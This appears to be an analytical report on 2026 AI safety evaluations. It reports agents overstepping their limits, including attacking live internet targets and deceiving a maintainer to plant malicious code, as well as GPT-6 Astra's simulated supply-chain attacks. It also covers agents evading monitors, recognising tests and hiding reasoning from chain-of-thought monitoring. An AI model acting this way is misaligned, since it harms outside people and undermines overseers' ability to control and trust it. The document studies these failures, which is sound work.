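For the direct questions, the researchers used records of their own colleagues working with Claude Code. They had the simulator act out the same everyday tasks, then asked models which of two transcripts came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the simulated surroundings were fairly convincing. But models could reliably distinguish the sabotage scenarios from everyday work, often because the stakes were unusually high.

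Souly and colleagues argue that this second kind of awareness may be partly unavoidable and need not invalidate the test. If a laboratory really gave a model such a sensitive task, the model might suspect a test there too, and would then behave as it had in the simulation. This argument is reasonable for a single short task, but over weeks of real work a model could gather evidence that the situation was genuine, and a short test can't reproduce that.

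Models can also learn where they are from the computer they run on. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent in an isolated test environment. Despite initial precautions, the agent worked out that it was at AISI, identified one of the institute's operators and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. The first error occurs when a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, and the second may occur when a model attacks a target because it thinks the target is fake. A developer with reassuring results therefore has to worry about the first error, and an institute with alarming results about the second.

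### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026 UK AISI saw agents misbehave outside a simulation. Its staff were comparing two cyber ranges and made 122 runs on them with seven models. They had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

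According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Some of the other actions had a limited effect on the outside world, but the investigation found no resulting harm.

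The two actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came from one run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore crossed the line in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02, but it assumes independent runs, so the result can't be used to dismiss chance as an explanation. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. The figures are good evidence that Mythos 5 can behave this way, but they don't reliably measure how often it would.

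AISI had not instructed any agent to deceive, and described the deception as a by-product of the agents' persistence in trying to complete their task. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs an agent had what it needed to solve the task as intended and still went outside the range. AISI had also not told the agents to leave the rest of the internet alone, because it thought models with alignment training didn't need such instructions.

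UK AISI could not say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, because its early analysis gave "a mixed picture". An agent that believed everything around it was simulated would have less intent to deceive, but the maintainer who received its messages would be no better off.

Because the institute was also reporting on its own mistakes, it had a stake in how readers understood the incident, much as a developer does with its system card. It admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to catch such behaviour during a test. It planned an independent review by METR and published changes to its security on 1 October.

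### The developers' responses

Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5 on 9 June, more than six weeks before the incident, so the incident adds to the card without contradicting anything Anthropic had said about these runs. The card included a related warning in UK AISI's sabotage result, but that result concerns a different failure. A model that commits sabotage works against the purpose of its task, while the Mythos 5 agent pursued its task by means nobody had approved, so a model could pass every sabotage test and still behave this way.

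OpenAI (2026) published its account on 4 August, a day after UK AISI told the company about the incident. Its figures match the institute's because it was reporting the institute's findings, so the match is not independent confirmation. OpenAI described its model's two actions in more detail. While trying to get into the simulated network, GPT-5.6 Sol used outside accounts and services, including access that another company's agent had left exposed. It also made part of its test set-up reachable from the internet. OpenAI wrote that this second attempt did not work and that there was no evidence of contact with a real outside system.

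OpenAI also said that the prompt had named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. The agents had no guidance on how they could use the internet, but the limits on targets make their conduct a little harder to excuse than UK AISI's list of causes might suggest.

In the same post, OpenAI disclosed a separate incident at Irregular. Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. One model attacked a real website whose address happened to match the name of a fictional target. Unlike the models in UK AISI's test, this model had been given false information about its environment.

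Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, all in tests built by one outside partner. In these tests too, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic searched a large archive of transcripts for similar cases, had Claude review 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found nothing else as severe. The assessment did not cover UK AISI's incident, but Anthropic planned to examine the transcripts from it.

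On 23 October AISI posted *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, its own analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. The analysis is worded more firmly than the original report, which left open how much of the behaviour came from the design of the test.

By then Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 in its own simulations. The rates from those simulations, about 30% and 80%, can't be compared with the 21% from UK AISI's live runs because the scenarios were different. They do suggest that Mythos 5.1 improved on Mythos 5, but UK AISI could not check this before launch because Anthropic had withheld the new model.

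### GPT-6 Astra: OpenAI's case for better alignment

OpenAI also had an incident that July, when its agents broke out of an internal hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and UK AISI then each designed a test based on what had gone wrong that summer and ran it on GPT-6 Astra. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one test and worse on the other.

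OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at Astra's release on 3 September, states that the model is "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". The table shows some of the evidence from the system card and, in the last row, UK AISI's result. Lower figures are better in every row.

| What the model did | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
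| Tried to get round a monitor that had blocked a command | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted, forbidden target during a very hard hacking task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome, such as a data leak, in simulated office work | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Took a seriously misaligned action in simulated coding work | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
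| Falsified data labels | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack | UK AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI's evidence is broad. To simulate coding work, it took 54,218 real tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had each model produce the next turn. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's as serious. The examples OpenAI printed are believable cases of a model overstepping at work. For instance, when asked to look into duplicate notifications, Astra extracted a service's secret credential and used it to read messages without permission.

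OpenAI's planted-target test is the closest to UK AISI's. OpenAI chose some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and hid a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on such a system in more than half of its attempts. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem properly in 1.3% of attempts. OpenAI says it did not design any training specifically for this test, though its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in general.

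Several of these tests are too small to detect rare behaviour reliably. Apollo Research, a private organisation that tests for deception, ran Astra 10,000 times and found 17 cases of falsified labels. It had run GPT-5.6 Sol only 100 times. With 100 runs of Astra, it would have had about an 84% chance of finding no cases. A result of 0% in the table therefore means only that the behaviour is uncommon in that setting. On 9 September OpenAI revised the card to stress that such results do not establish reliability in other settings.

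### UK AISI's supply-chain test

UK AISI based its test on recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated every system Astra contacted, so it could not harm anyone. The institute switched off the filters meant to block hacking.

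In the simulations, Astra invented identities to deceive developers and contributed malicious code to software outside the scope of the exercise. It sometimes made legitimate contributions first to gain trust. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the rates the institute published on 28 September. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

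OpenAI had already described the test in the card 25 days earlier, but with a different figure. In the card's results, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

The 29.2% and the 12% can't describe the same set of runs. No whole number of attacks out of 499 runs gives 29.2%, since 145 rounds to 29.1% and 146 to 29.3%. A stricter definition of an attack doesn't explain the gap. The institute's figure counts completed attacks, while OpenAI's wording could cover a wider range of malicious actions, which would make OpenAI's figure the higher one if the runs were the same. UK AISI was still doing follow-up experiments when OpenAI wrote the card. The September figure most likely comes from a later or narrower set of simulations, though it could also reflect a different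 checkpoint. Neither figure shows that Astra's behaviour changed between the two dates.

The difference between Astra and its predecessor is unlikely to be due to chance. If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that gives rates of 29.2% and 6.3% is 48 each, with 14 attacks against 3. Fisher's exact test then gives a p-value of about 0.006, and more runs at the same rates would lower it.

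The drop from 60 attacks to 2 is one of the most useful results in the card. UK AISI's report on the July incident had listed the lack of explicit instructions about the internet as a possible cause. Here the institute tested such an instruction, and it removed nearly all of the behaviour, at least for Astra in a simulation. But the model still ignored a fairly clear rule in 0.4% of cases, so a company running thousands of such tasks would expect to see some attacks.

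Astra was also more likely than its predecessors to ask for permission before acting. According to the card, it tried to get the user's permission for certain actions 81% of the time, whereas Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automatic reply, even when its own reasoning identified the reply as automatic. According to Help Net Security, the reply was an instruction to use its best judgement. A human supervisor answering these requests would have had a chance to stop Astra, but not the older models.

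### Whether both conclusions can hold

OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned is consistent with UK AISI's result if it describes an average. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on nearly everything OpenAI measured, and a model can improve in most situations while getting worse in one. OpenAI's more specific claim, that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope, is too broad. In UK AISI's simulations, Astra left its scope to complete an attack more than four times as often as its predecessor, which contradicts the claim for this kind of task.

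Skill probably accounts for part of the difference, since completing an attack takes ability as well as willingness. GPT-5.6 Sol may have attempted attacks that it couldn't finish, and GPT-5.5 may have lacked the ability altogether. But UK AISI also reported that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate, which includes more than completed attacks. And to someone whose software is under attack, it doesn't matter whether the model has become more willing or only more able.

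The opposite result in OpenAI's planted-target test is harder to explain. Breaking into a system that belongs to the test looks a lot like cheating, which OpenAI's training penalises. That training may not have discouraged attacks on an outside open-source project, which are a longer and less familiar route to the same goal. If so, both organisations measured real behaviour, but OpenAI's result applies to fewer situations than its summary implies.

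Averages also hide differences in severity. Retrying a blocked command and deceiving a stranger into installing malicious code each count as one failure in their respective tests. In the coding simulation, OpenAI reserved its highest severity level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and reported that it had never observed Astra taking one. Two sections later in the same card, OpenAI describes Astra building trust with a project's developers in order to slip in malicious code. This looks much like such a plan, although Astra did it to complete the assigned task.

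OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an unflattering result on release day, before UK AISI had published anything. But it put the result deep in the card. The safety overview lists the seven points OpenAI considers most important and presents the alignment tests that favour Astra. It does not mention UK AISI's test, so customers who read only the overview would not learn that a government tester had found the model attacking outside targets. UK AISI's later post included the comparison with earlier models, which OpenAI had left out of its description of the test.

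### How much the Astra tests can prove

Astra often considered the possibility that UK AISI's environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. The institute named this as the main limitation of its work, because if Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nobody could get hurt, the result would be much weaker evidence about real deployments. But the institute had reason not to dismiss the result, since a model that attacks whenever it believes it is in a simulation is dangerous if that belief is sometimes wrong. In earlier incidents, models from other developers had decided that their surroundings were partly fake, and had then acted against real targets.

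Real incidents make the behaviour more plausible but don't show how often it happens. Besides the Hugging Face attack, Help Net Security mentions that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health insurance statistics and accessed non-public files. It doesn't identify the model. UK AISI concluded only that Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation, and noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block them.

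OpenAI's reassuring results have the same weakness. In the coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI checked whether this explained the improvement by excluding every task in which either model had shown such awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The check is a good one, but it can't exclude tasks in which a model recognised the test without saying so.

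Apollo Research concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. In about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated. Apollo had only three days for its tests, with access to the model's reasoning for two of them. The improvement on falsified labels, from 36% to 0.17%, is therefore weaker evidence than it appears in the table.

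All of these checks depend on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI admits that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. Merely telling the model about a monitor could lead it to write much less. Government evidence supports OpenAI's admission. According to OpenAI, UK AISI's tests suggest that the length of task Astra can complete without any written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.
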